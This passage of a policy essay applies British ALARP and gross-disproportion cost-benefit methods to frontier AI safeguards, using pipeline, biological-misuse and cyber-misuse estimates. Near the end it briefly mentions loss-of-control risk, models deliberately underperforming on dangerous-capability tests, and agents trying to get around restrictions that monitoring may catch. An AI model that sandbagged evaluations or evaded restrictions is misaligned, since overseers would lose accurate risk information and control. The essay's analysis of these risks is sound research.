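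Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the industry-wide list on its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

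The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe the change broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

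The rewrite also tightened some things. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models and aims to have outside experts review them. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. About once a year, another outsider will check whether the company followed its main procedures. That review excludes substantive outcomes, so it would not assess whether the company should have done more, which is the central question under SFAIRP.

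British law would not automatically have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because HSE allows a company to abandon a voluntary standard that goes beyond good practice. The outcome would have depended on whether a regulator had already recognised pausing as good practice. METR's count suggests that a regulator could have done so, since two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, most of the published policies set conditions for halting deployment and for halting development.

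If an approved code had contained those conditions, no company could have removed them by editing its own policy. The regulator would have needed a minister's consent to weaken the code, and the developers' reasons would have faced public scrutiny. HSE accepts weaker controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people had thought. Anthropic's argument was instead about its competitors. A British code would only partly answer that argument, because it would not bind rivals in other countries.

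Anthropic concludes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. In its industry-wide list, Anthropic mostly asks developers to make "a strong argument" that their safeguards are sufficient, so the list would need work before it could serve as a code. Its plan for its own models is easier to audit. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. An auditor could run the same attacks on the old and new filters and compare the results.

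Regulator-endorsed codes can be slow to produce. HSE issued its engineered stone guidance in 2026, two years after two young workers died, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. A regulator could put requirements that rarely change, such as testing before release, in an approved code and keep the technical details in guidance, which it can revise without a minister's consent.

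### Borrowing from other industries and from the best developer

Where a hazard has no good practice of its own, HSE considers whether practice from comparable situations would transfer. This approach suits parts of AI safety. Stealing model weights is much like stealing other valuable data, and Anthropic's security plans already referred to ISO 27001, a general standard for information security. Companies could also set up internal audit and appoint a senior risk officer without waiting for research. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer.

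Britain's 2000 regulations on genetically modified microbes offer a legal model. They required laboratories to follow 14 general principles of good microbiological and occupational safety practice, and to keep up with developments in science and technology. Parliament could likewise require AI developers to follow accepted practice as it improves. But older industries offer little guidance on how well a filter must withstand people who try thousands of ways to get past it. That standard will have to come mainly from AI developers and the people who test their models.

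One way to identify established good practice is to look at the most careful developer. If one company already runs a second filter against requests for help with biological weapons, its rivals will struggle to claim that such a filter is impossible. Anthropic has adopted a mild version of this idea. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

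HSE tells inspectors not to enforce a high standard just because a few employers have adopted it, since those employers may have had their own reasons to go beyond the law. This sensibly protects small firms and avoids punishing a company for experimenting with extra safeguards. But HSE advises designers of new plants to compare their plans with the safety achieved by the best designs. In court, where the developer bears the burden of proof, a competitor's working filter would be strong evidence that the same filter was reasonably practicable for the developer. The developer would need to explain why the filter would cost it far more or protect far fewer people.

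## How British regulators weigh cost against risk

Good practice settles most cases. Where none exists, or it is out of date or doesn't quite fit the hazard, the company has to weigh cost against risk itself. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, simplifies this to two questions: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do it?

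Many companies can answer in words. Where the danger or the expense is large, they may also use cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on both a safety measure and the harm it would prevent. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft for judging companies' calculations, gives the rule as a formula. The company must adopt the measure unless:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

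The disproportion factor is the k in the earlier comparison with negligence. A factor of 2 would require the developer to install the second filter against biological weapons requests, because the filter's ratio of cost to benefit is 1.5.

### A gas pipeline, step by step

*Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from UKOPA, the association of British onshore pipeline operators, works through several examples with fictional figures. In one, a rural pipeline poses enough societal risk that its operator has to look for ways to reduce it.

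1. **Define the baseline.** The operator estimates the risk from the pipeline as it stands. It multiplies the yearly frequency of each kind of failure by the number of casualties that failure would cause, then adds up the results. The total is 0.000431 expected casualties a year, or about one every 2,300 years.
2. **List the options.** The operator could lay protective slabs over 300 metres of pipe, or replace that stretch with thicker-walled pipe.
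3. **Estimate the deaths averted.** Slabs would reduce the expected casualties to 0.0000612 a year, a fall of 0.00037. The calculation treats every casualty as a death, although some would be life-changing injuries.
4. **Value them.** At £2.5 million for each death prevented, the slabs are worth £925 a year.
5. **Find the net cost.** The slabs cost £375,000. The operator would subtract any money they saved it, but the example assumes no savings.
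6. **Put costs and benefits on the same timescale.** The example spreads the cost evenly over 40 years, which gives £9,375 a year. A fuller analysis would discount, meaning that it would give less weight to money and benefits that arrive later.
7. **Compare.** £9,375 divided by £925 is 10.1.

UKOPA recommends a disproportion factor of 10 for operators that have not already set their own, so the slabs are a borderline case. The thicker pipe would cost £1 million and has a ratio of 24.9, which is grossly disproportionate according to the guide.

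A suburban pipeline in the same guide has almost the same expected casualties but needs only 100 metres of slabs. The ratio there is 3.4, so the operator has to do more.

HSE told inspectors to compare every option with the same baseline, because the choice of baseline can decide the result. The thicker pipe has a ratio of 24.9 when compared with the original pipeline. If the operator assumed that the slabs were already in place, the ratio would rise to about 200, because the thicker pipe would cost an extra £15,625 a year and avert only another 0.0000316 deaths. A company could therefore rule out a better safeguard by first assuming that a cheap one was in place. HSE also required companies to adopt every reasonably practicable option or combination of options, so they could not simply pick the cheapest one that passed the test.

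### What the company may count

A company may count the cost of buying, installing and running the measure, training staff to use it, and any extra maintenance. It may also count profit lost while a plant is shut down for the work. But if the plant was going to shut down for maintenance anyway, ONR accepts only the cost of the days the work adds.

Delayed income is different from lost income. If engineers stop an oil platform to fit a safety system, the oil stays in the field and the company can sell it later. Under HSE's checklist, the company may count the interest on the delayed income and some extra operating expenses as costs, but not the full value of the oil. An AI developer that postponed a release by a month would face the same question of how many sales it had lost and how many were only delayed.

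The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells inspectors to challenge inflated costs. A company may count only the cost of what the safety measure needs, with "no gold plating or deluxe measures", and only costs it bears itself.

The benefits include every death, injury and illness that the measure would prevent, among the public as well as the workforce. They can also include the avoided cost of emergency services, evacuation and decontamination. If a measure considered for one type of accident would also prevent another, the benefits of preventing both count.

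Savings to the company reduce the cost and do not count as safety benefits. Suppose the slabs on the rural pipeline saved the operator £1,000 a year in repairs. The net cost would fall to £8,375 and the ratio to 9.1, so the operator would have to install them. If the operator instead added the £1,000 to the benefits, the ratio would fall to 4.9. HSE notes that some companies do this and that it can bias the result in favour of safety.

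### The value of preventing a fatality

The value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is a price for small reductions in risk across many people. Suppose a measure reduces the chance of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. It would be expected to prevent one death, though nobody can say in advance whose. At a VPF of £2.3 million, that reduction is worth £23 per person.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated on 13 November 2026, puts the total cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1.69 million of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output, insurance and administration. HSE says analysts should use these values in most cost-benefit analyses of health and safety measures, but recommends testing how much the result depends on them.

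Other organisations use slightly different figures. UKOPA adjusted HSE's 2001 benchmark of £1 million for retail price inflation to get £2.5 million, which it treats as a minimum. The transport department's figure for 2024 is £2.153 million, according to *greenbook* (Coverdale, 2026), the manual for a software package that applies the Treasury's appraisal rules. The highest of the three figures is 16% above the lowest, which is small compared with other disagreements in this kind of calculation.

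HSE estimates that an employer bears about £111,000, or 5%, of the £2.26 million cost of a fatal accident. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore spend far too little on safety, so the calculation uses the cost to everyone.

### Discounting

A company usually pays for a safety measure at the start and gets the benefits over many years. Discounting reduces later amounts by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3.5% a year, £1 million in 20 years is worth about £500,000 today.

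HSE followed the Treasury, which recommended a discount rate of 3.5% until October 2026. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) explains that the Treasury reached this rate by adding 0.5% because people prefer benefits sooner, 1% for the risk of catastrophe, and 2% because people in future should be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them.

HSE discounted safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year. It assumed that people value safety more as they get richer, so the VPF would rise by about 2% a year on top of inflation. Applying a 3.5% discount rate to a value that grows by 2% a year is roughly the same as applying a 1.5% rate to a fixed value. At that rate, £1 million of safety benefits in 20 years' time is worth about £740,000 today.

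Discounting can also favour delay. At an annual discount rate of 3.5%, a £10 million clean-up counts as £3.6 million if the company puts it off for 30 years. ONR typically rejects this argument for postponing the decommissioning of nuclear facilities.

The Treasury has now changed its discount rates. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed in the autumn Budget that the main rate would fall from 3.5% to 3% and that the government will review it every five years. The change followed a review co-led by a University of York professor (University of York, 2026). According to Coverdale, guidance published on 28 October sets 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. The Treasury advises against discounting beyond that.

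The same guidance withdrew a separate 1.5% rate for health and ruled out different rates for different types of proposal. HSE's 1.5% for safety may still hold, because it came from a rising VPF, not a special rate. The figures Coverdale lists imply that the Treasury now expects consumption per person to grow by 1.5% a year. HSE's old method, applied to the new figures, would again give 1.5% (3% minus 1.5%). HSE's cost-benefit guidance predates the change, so a company would be wise to state which rates it used and show the result with the alternative.

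### How large a disproportion is gross?

The best-known factors come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE dates its submission to 1987, and ONR attributes the figures to John Locke, a former director general of HSE. Later guidance mostly used the same range.

| Source | Disproportion factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B submission | Up to 3 for workers; about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones | ONR's current guide repeats it |
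| HSE's hazardous installations notes | At least 1, possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region; at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region | Withdrawn |
| UKOPA's pipeline guide | 10, unless the operator already has its own value | Current industry guidance |
| Ireland's energy regulator, as UKOPA reports it | At least 2, with a robust justification for anything below 10 | Mandatory for the operators it covers in Ireland |

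The factor rises with the risk, so preventing a death justifies more spending where people are already in more danger. With HSE's current value, a company may have to spend up to about £22.6 million for each expected death prevented if the factor is 10, or about £4.5 million if it is 2. The comparison does not apply in the unacceptable region.

None of these factors is law, because no court has put a number on the *Edwards* test. The two hazardous installations notes, SPC/Permissioning/37 and SPC/Permissioning/39, had the most detailed advice on how the factor should rise, but HSE has marked both as withdrawn. HSE's older cost-benefit guidance for inspectors is now archived. Industry still uses this guidance. UKOPA updated its guide in January 2026 and based its method on SPC/Permissioning/37 and an archived copy of HSE's cost-benefit principles.

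ONR published the current version of its guide for nuclear inspectors, NS-TAST-GD-005 issue 12.3, in October 2025 and plans to review it in January 2029. The guide presents the Sizewell B factors as Locke's suggestions and says that there is no definitive legal guidance on what counts as gross disproportion. It sets no VPF or discount rate of its own, and says that ONR follows HSE's older guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

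### Testing the pipeline result

The table shows a sensitivity analysis for the slabs on the rural pipeline, which changes the inputs to see whether the answer changes. The first row uses UKOPA's figures, and each of the other rows changes one input.

| Change | Ratio | Must the operator install the slabs, with a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | Borderline |
| Use HSE's value of £2.264 million for each death | 11.2 | No |
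| Assume the slabs save £1,000 a year in repairs | 9.1 | Yes |
| Discount the benefits at an effective 1.5% | 13.6 | No |
| Discount the benefits at the Treasury's new rates, with no growth in the VPF | 17.5 | No |
| Assume failures are three times as frequent | 3.4 | Yes |
| Assume failures are a third as frequent | 30.4 | No |

Discounting raises the ratio because the operator pays for the slabs up front, while most of the benefits come later. UKOPA's simpler method does not discount the benefits, which favours safety.

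The frequency of failures is the most important input and the hardest to estimate, so an auditor should check it before any other number in the file. HSE warned that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Under HSE's checklist, if the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that uncertainty, the result is not a compelling reason to leave the measure out, unless the company has already used the most cautious value. With a disproportion factor of 10 and inputs uncertain by a factor of three, the ratio would have to exceed 30 to justify leaving a measure out. The ratio for the slabs is far below that, and even the thicker pipe's, at 24.9, is too low. UKOPA tells the operator to recheck its assumptions about the slabs, and allows it to omit the slabs only if those assumptions are already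 cautious.

Some verdicts survive the test. HSE's checklist describes a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The yearly chance of an explosion is one in 100,000, and the plant will run for another 25 years. At the values HSE used then, eliminating the risk would be worth:

- £6,250 for the deaths (20 × £1.25 million × 1/100,000 × 25)
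- £1,400 for the serious injuries
- £550 for the slight injuries

The total is £8,200, so with a factor of 10 the company might have to spend about £82,000. If the only way to remove the risk cost £1 million, the cost would be 122 times the total. If the explosion were ten times as likely, the ratio would still be 12, which is above 10, so the company could refuse the measure without knowing the probability very precisely.

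The £82,000 is small, even though the accident could kill 20 people, because the explosion is so unlikely. If the sum seems too low, the first thing to check is the estimate of one in 100,000.

### What the calculation cannot settle

HSE relies on judgment in each case to decide whether a disproportion is gross, and has never produced an algorithm for it. Under the withdrawn notes, the whole team that assessed a site's safety case made that judgment, not a single inspector.

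A company cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone. ONR does not expect such an analysis in most cases, and wants the justification to centre on a reasoned explanation of why the company can't reasonably do more. It also says that the analysis cannot override a legal duty, or justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. Good practice remains the minimum, so a pipeline operator whose industry code required slabs could not use a ratio of 10.1, or even 30, to justify weaker protection.

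ONR holds every dutyholder to the same standard, whatever its size or ability to pay. The one small allowance is that a company with several improvements to make can sometimes count the difficulty of making them all at once as part of the "time" or "trouble" involved. For AI, this standard would mean that a start-up could not leave out a safeguard because it was short of money, and that a very rich developer would not have to spend more per expected death than a small one.

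### Are the factors arbitrary?

The disproportion factors are to some extent arbitrary. Nobody has derived the factor of 10 from anything, and 8 or 15 would be just as easy to defend. HSE admitted in a now-withdrawn note that an upper value of 10 "has been suggested" but that the way the factor changes with risk was "still unclear". It commissioned research on the question in 2008–09. The Sizewell B figures are nearly forty years old, and ONR still has nothing more authoritative to give its inspectors. It would be silly for an operator to install slabs at a ratio of 9.9 and refuse them at 10.1.

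The usual defence of shared numbers is that they make decisions comparable. *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, an older government document, argues that wider use of evidence-based values would make decisions more consistent. Safety spending would rise in some areas and fall in others where the benefits did not justify the costs. HSE similarly says that cost-benefit analysis allows comparisons on a consistent basis and gives the decision "a measure of transparency".

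This reply is partly convincing. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is also arbitrary, but drivers and police officers can all use it. If two auditors disagree about the pipeline, they can find the line in the calculation where they differ, which is hard to do when each has only an overall impression that the slabs are too expensive. But a common factor makes results comparable only if companies estimate risk in comparable ways. The suggested factors range from about 1 to 10, and an estimate of accident frequency can easily be wrong by as much as tenfold. Two operators could use the same factor for similar pipelines and reach opposite conclusions because one had assumed fewer failures.

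The factors work best as defaults that a company must justify departing from. In the chemical plant example, HSE starts from 10 and requires the company to justify anything lower, and the Irish regulator does much the same. An auditor can then check whether the company used the default and, if it didn't, whether it chose its own factor before or after it saw the ratio. A regulator for frontier AI could set a default without knowing the ideal factor, as long as it published the default before developers did their calculations.

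## Weighing cost against catastrophic AI risk

The rural pipeline arithmetic would work just as well for an AI model. But a pipeline operator can start from records of how often pipes fail, while an AI developer has no past catastrophes to count.

### An invented safeguard

This example uses made-up figures. A developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 100,000 people. A safeguard costing £500 million a year would halve that chance.

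1. The safeguard lowers the yearly chance by 1 in 2,000. Multiplied by 100,000 deaths, that averts 50 expected deaths a year.
2. At an illustrative £2 million for each death prevented, the safeguard is worth £100 million a year.
3. £500 million divided by £100 million gives a ratio of 5.

The developer must install the safeguard if the disproportion factor is 10, and may refuse it if the factor is 2. (A model this dangerous would also be far above any upper limit scaled from HSE's figure for 50 deaths. The example leaves that aside.)

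The next table shows what happens if the risk estimate is ten times too high or ten times too low. The safeguard still halves the risk in each row.

| True yearly chance without the safeguard | Expected deaths averted | Ratio | With a factor of 10 | With a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 50 | May refuse | May refuse |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 5 | Must install | May refuse |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 0.5 | Must install | Must install |

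An auditor can check the £500 million cost against invoices and the £2 million against government guidance. But two auditors who agree on both figures and the disproportion factor can still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about the size of the risk. The assumption that the safeguard halves the risk is also a guess. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the ratio of cost to benefit would be 25 rather than 5.

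With a factor of 10, the developer may refuse the safeguard only if the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 2,000. The auditor needs to check only whether the developer has shown that the risk is below that figure, and doesn't need to know the risk itself. HSE's checklist makes the test stricter when inputs are uncertain. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10, the ratio would have to exceed 100, and the developer would have to show that the chance was below 1 in 20,000.

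### An AI system that does fit the method

For some uses of AI, all the numbers needed to weigh cost against risk are available. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), which has two HSE co-authors, tests a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. It compares the model with a human inspector, who costs £350 an image, and with a combination in which the inspector checks the model's most serious findings.

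On 246 test images, the model passed two of 64 cracked welds as sound. The researchers used its error rates, the cost of repairs and an estimated range of costs for a failed weld to work out when each option was cheapest. For example, if every defect were a crack, the combined option would be the best choice when more than 87.2% of welds had no defect.

An auditor could rerun the test images and change the repair costs. But no test set for a frontier model contains real catastrophes, so researchers have to build an estimate from evidence about smaller steps.

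### Estimates for biological misuse

For biological weapons, the usual evidence comes from uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that these studies are common because reliable estimates of the risk itself are lacking.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, converted possible study results into expected deaths. The analysis covers only attacks in which one person or a very small group makes a virus that starts an epidemic. It combines six quantities:

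- the number of people with various levels of scientific training
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then supposed that AI had reached two thresholds: in a randomised trial, it enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and an expert panel judged its attack plans satisfactory. The brackets show 90% ranges.

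| | Without this AI help | With it, and no further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model. Their median estimate with AI help was 8,000 deaths a year, with a range from 550 to 250,000.

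The top of Righetti's range for deaths with AI help is about 250 times the bottom. The estimate could still settle some cases, because on the central figures AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. With a factor of 10, a developer would have to install the £500 million safeguard if it prevented 25 of those deaths, or about one in 500.

But those 12,000 deaths are the total from all AI systems with these abilities. If five developers sell equally capable models, an attacker blocked by a safeguard on one can switch to another. Each developer could then argue that its own safeguard would prevent almost no deaths, although the same safeguard on all five models might prevent most of them. A regulator could rule out this argument by telling each developer to assume that its rivals have the same safeguard.

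Another approach is to ask experts for the probability directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

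In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. That reduction would avert at least 850 expected deaths a year, worth £1.7 billion a year at £2 million per death. AI developers control only the first of these two measures, so an auditor would need to know how much of the reduction came from it.

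A laboratory trial gives some idea of how far to trust such judgments. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks related to making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Share of novices who completed all three tasks | Median forecast | Result |
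|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models from summer 2025 | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. Virologists made the worst predictions and superforecasters the best. Forecasters had earlier underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, so an auditor can't simply correct expert estimates in one direction.

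Before they saw the results, the same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. If these were risk estimates for the invented example, the first group would get a ratio of at least 100 and the second a ratio of at most 0.5. The tenfold error assumed in that example was, if anything, too small.

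The forecasters' estimates moved noticeably closer together after they learned the trial's results and saw each other's answers, although the median fell only to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what their estimates would be if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median answer was 0.7%. A regulator could record such answers before a trial and use them to decide which results would require new safeguards.

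### Estimates for cyber misuse

Cybercrime is common, so researchers have more data on it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. For each one, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. It then estimates how each quantity would change as AI scored higher on hacking tests.

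For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine security experts made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, so for the other scenarios the researchers used a language model to play five imaginary experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they used both methods, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in places more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts who disagree could find the step they disagree on, which would also help auditors.

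*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to worldwide cybercrime costs. The estimate starts from a baseline of $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The evidence about the model's ability is fairly good. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. But the researchers chose many of the other inputs themselves, including how much each kind of restricted access would reduce the harm. They also left out the help AI gives defenders. If defenders' AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from phishing and other simple attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Those simple attacks account for about 73% of the original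 total, and few of them are close to catastrophic.

Anterola and colleagues are therefore confident in only one numerical conclusion, that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. To get below that figure, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. The researchers treat this as an audit target, which is useful because an auditor can measure how often identity checks let the wrong people in and how often users get past the model's refusals.

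They tried the same approach on biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to set a threshold. Without a record of successful sophisticated attacks, nobody can check the model's predictions.

### What is missing for loss of control

The misuse models all start with a person who attempts an attack and then follow the steps that person must complete. Researchers have no comparable model of an AI system that escapes its operators' control and causes mass death.

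Anterola and colleagues studied AI systems that automate AI research, which could make loss of control more likely. They concluded that modelling the possible harms was not currently feasible because there was no precedent. They instead propose a limit on how much a model can speed up AI progress, which it would cross by making progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. An auditor might be able to apply that limit, but it doesn't provide an estimate of deaths to weigh against the cost of a safeguard.

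*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates cover AI in general rather than a particular model in a given year, and they don't show how much any safeguard would reduce the risk.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer want developers to publish risk estimates, including one for dangers the developers have not thought of. They reviewed five developers' frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none included a process for estimating the probabilities of risks. They expect critics to attack any published numbers, and they regard that criticism as the purpose of publishing them.

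That is a good argument for public debate, but in an audit, the developer can pick a low number if nobody can test it. Collman and colleagues also point out that a highly capable model may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, a problem that does not arise when testing welds.

A developer could still measure some of the steps that could lead to catastrophe. It can record how often its agents try to get around restrictions and how often its monitoring catches them. But it lacks a figure for the chance that an undetected attempt leads to mass death. Estimating the overall risk requires multiplying the other numbers by that chance, so good measurements of the early steps cannot make up for its absence.

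### When the loss is extinction

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* relies on the gross disproportion test to handle the infinite severity of extinction, but the test works only if the loss is finite. If the loss were infinite, the developer would have to take every precaution that helped at all, including closing down. It also could not rank precautions, because a £1 million filter and a £1 billion one would both have infinite value. An auditor should therefore ask what finite figure the developer used for the loss.

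One way to value preventing extinction is to count everyone alive. At £2 million each, 8 billion lives come to £16,000 trillion, more than a century of the world's economic output. A safeguard that reduced the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £16 million, so the developer could refuse it if it cost £500 million. If the developer could refuse only when the cost was more than 10 times the benefit, it would have to buy a £500 million safeguard that reduced the yearly chance by at least one in 320 million.

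This removes the paradox, but the calculation would depend on the difference between a risk reduction of one in 320 million and one a hundred times smaller, which no test could detect.

Counting future generations would raise the figure again, possibly enormously. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments don't need to count them, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Counting future generations, they argue, would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Parliament could reasonably tell auditors to count only the present generation.

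Jones takes this approach in estimating what a whole country should spend. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of national income per head. The amount worth spending also depends on how well the spending works. In the model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

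Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of average consumption for the value of life, the justified spending is about 1.8% of national income.

Jones's main calculation assumes that the risk of extinction over about a decade is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of national income a year, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the best amount averaged slightly more than 8% across 10 million simulations. In about a third of them, it was zero because the risk was negligible or the spending would not work.

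These results are a strong argument for spending more on AI safety in general, but an auditor can't use them to decide whether a developer should have bought a particular safeguard. Jones had to assume how effective the spending would be, which is what the auditor needs to know. Jones's optimum also requires less spending than a SFAIRP duty with a disproportion factor of 10. Under the optimum, spending stops when the last dollar buys a dollar of benefit, whereas the duty would require spending until the last dollar bought only ten cents' worth.

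### What counts as a sacrifice

In *Edwards*, the sacrifice could be "in money, time or trouble". Suppose the £500 million in the invented example is made up of £150 million for computing power, £50 million for staff and £300 million in lost sales because each year's new model comes out two months late.

The computing cost is the easiest to check. If the developer rents chips, it can show the bill. If it owns them and has none to spare, it could instead count the profit those chips would have earned serving customers. It should not also count the value of the research they could have done, because a chip can't serve customers and run research at the same time.

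When costing the delay, the auditor can separate lost sales from postponed ones, as HSE does for oil platforms. If the auditor found that £200 million of the £300 million in sales would only be postponed, the safeguard's cost would fall to about £300 million plus some interest, and the ratio would fall from 5 to 3. Oil left in the ground can still be sold later, but an AI model may have only a few months before a better one replaces it, and a delay could permanently shorten that period. The auditor could use sales records from earlier releases to help estimate by how much.

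Users also lose out when a model is late or a filter blocks a harmless question. HSE lets a company count only the costs it bears itself, which include cancelled subscriptions but not the extra value users would have got from the model. This seems harsh if the model would have helped to cure diseases. Jones found in earlier work that people might accept relatively large risks from AI if it also reduced mortality.

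Those benefits matter, but ministers are better placed to weigh them when they set the upper limit on risk. If developers could count them, each one could weigh a cure it hopes for against the risk of catastrophe, and an auditor could not check either. A developer can also often keep much of the benefit by giving medical researchers supervised early access. An auditor should ask whether the developer considered this option before claiming the full cost of a delay.

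Losing a lead over rivals mostly means losing sales, which the developer has already counted as a cost. The loss is also smaller if rivals have to install the same safeguard.

### Would a less careful rival take the lead?

Developers also argue that keeping their lead serves safety, because a careful company that slows down may be overtaken by a careless one. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem", and cite a similar statement from Google DeepMind that its framework protects society only if others provide comparable protection. Jones told Gilson that the race is a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab has a reason to keep racing even though all would be better off if they all slowed down.

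The argument can be correct. If a delay reduces the careful developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by 1 in 2,000 but increases its rival's by 1 in 1,000, the delay increases the overall risk.

Under HSE's withdrawn instruction SPC/Permissioning/39, if a safety measure transferred risk to other people, the company had to subtract the added risk from the measure's benefits, but only to the extent that it controlled that risk. For example, a chemical company might replace one large tank with many small drums. Its neighbours would be safer, but the workers who changed the drums would be in more danger. Because the company controls their work, it would have to subtract this added danger from the benefit to the neighbours.

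An AI developer does not control its rivals. Under this rule, it would count the full benefit of its own delay but ignore the danger from a rival that overtook it.

Without the rule, any company could excuse itself by pointing to a worse competitor, and an auditor couldn't test the excuse because the competitor would hold the evidence about its own safeguards. But HSE wrote the rule for industrial sites, where a safety measure rarely helps a more dangerous competitor. In the example above, the rule would require a delay that increased the total risk.

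It is still the right rule for an individual company. But Parliament should consider the effect on rivals when it designs the duty because, unlike any developer, it can impose the same duty on every company that supplies models in Britain. It would need an international agreement to cover rivals that stay out of Britain.

The argument about rivals also does not apply to every safeguard. A filter that runs alongside a finished model costs money but need not delay the model's release. And some transferred risk is under the developer's control. If a new filter drives users to the developer's own older, unfiltered model, the added risk from that model counts in full.

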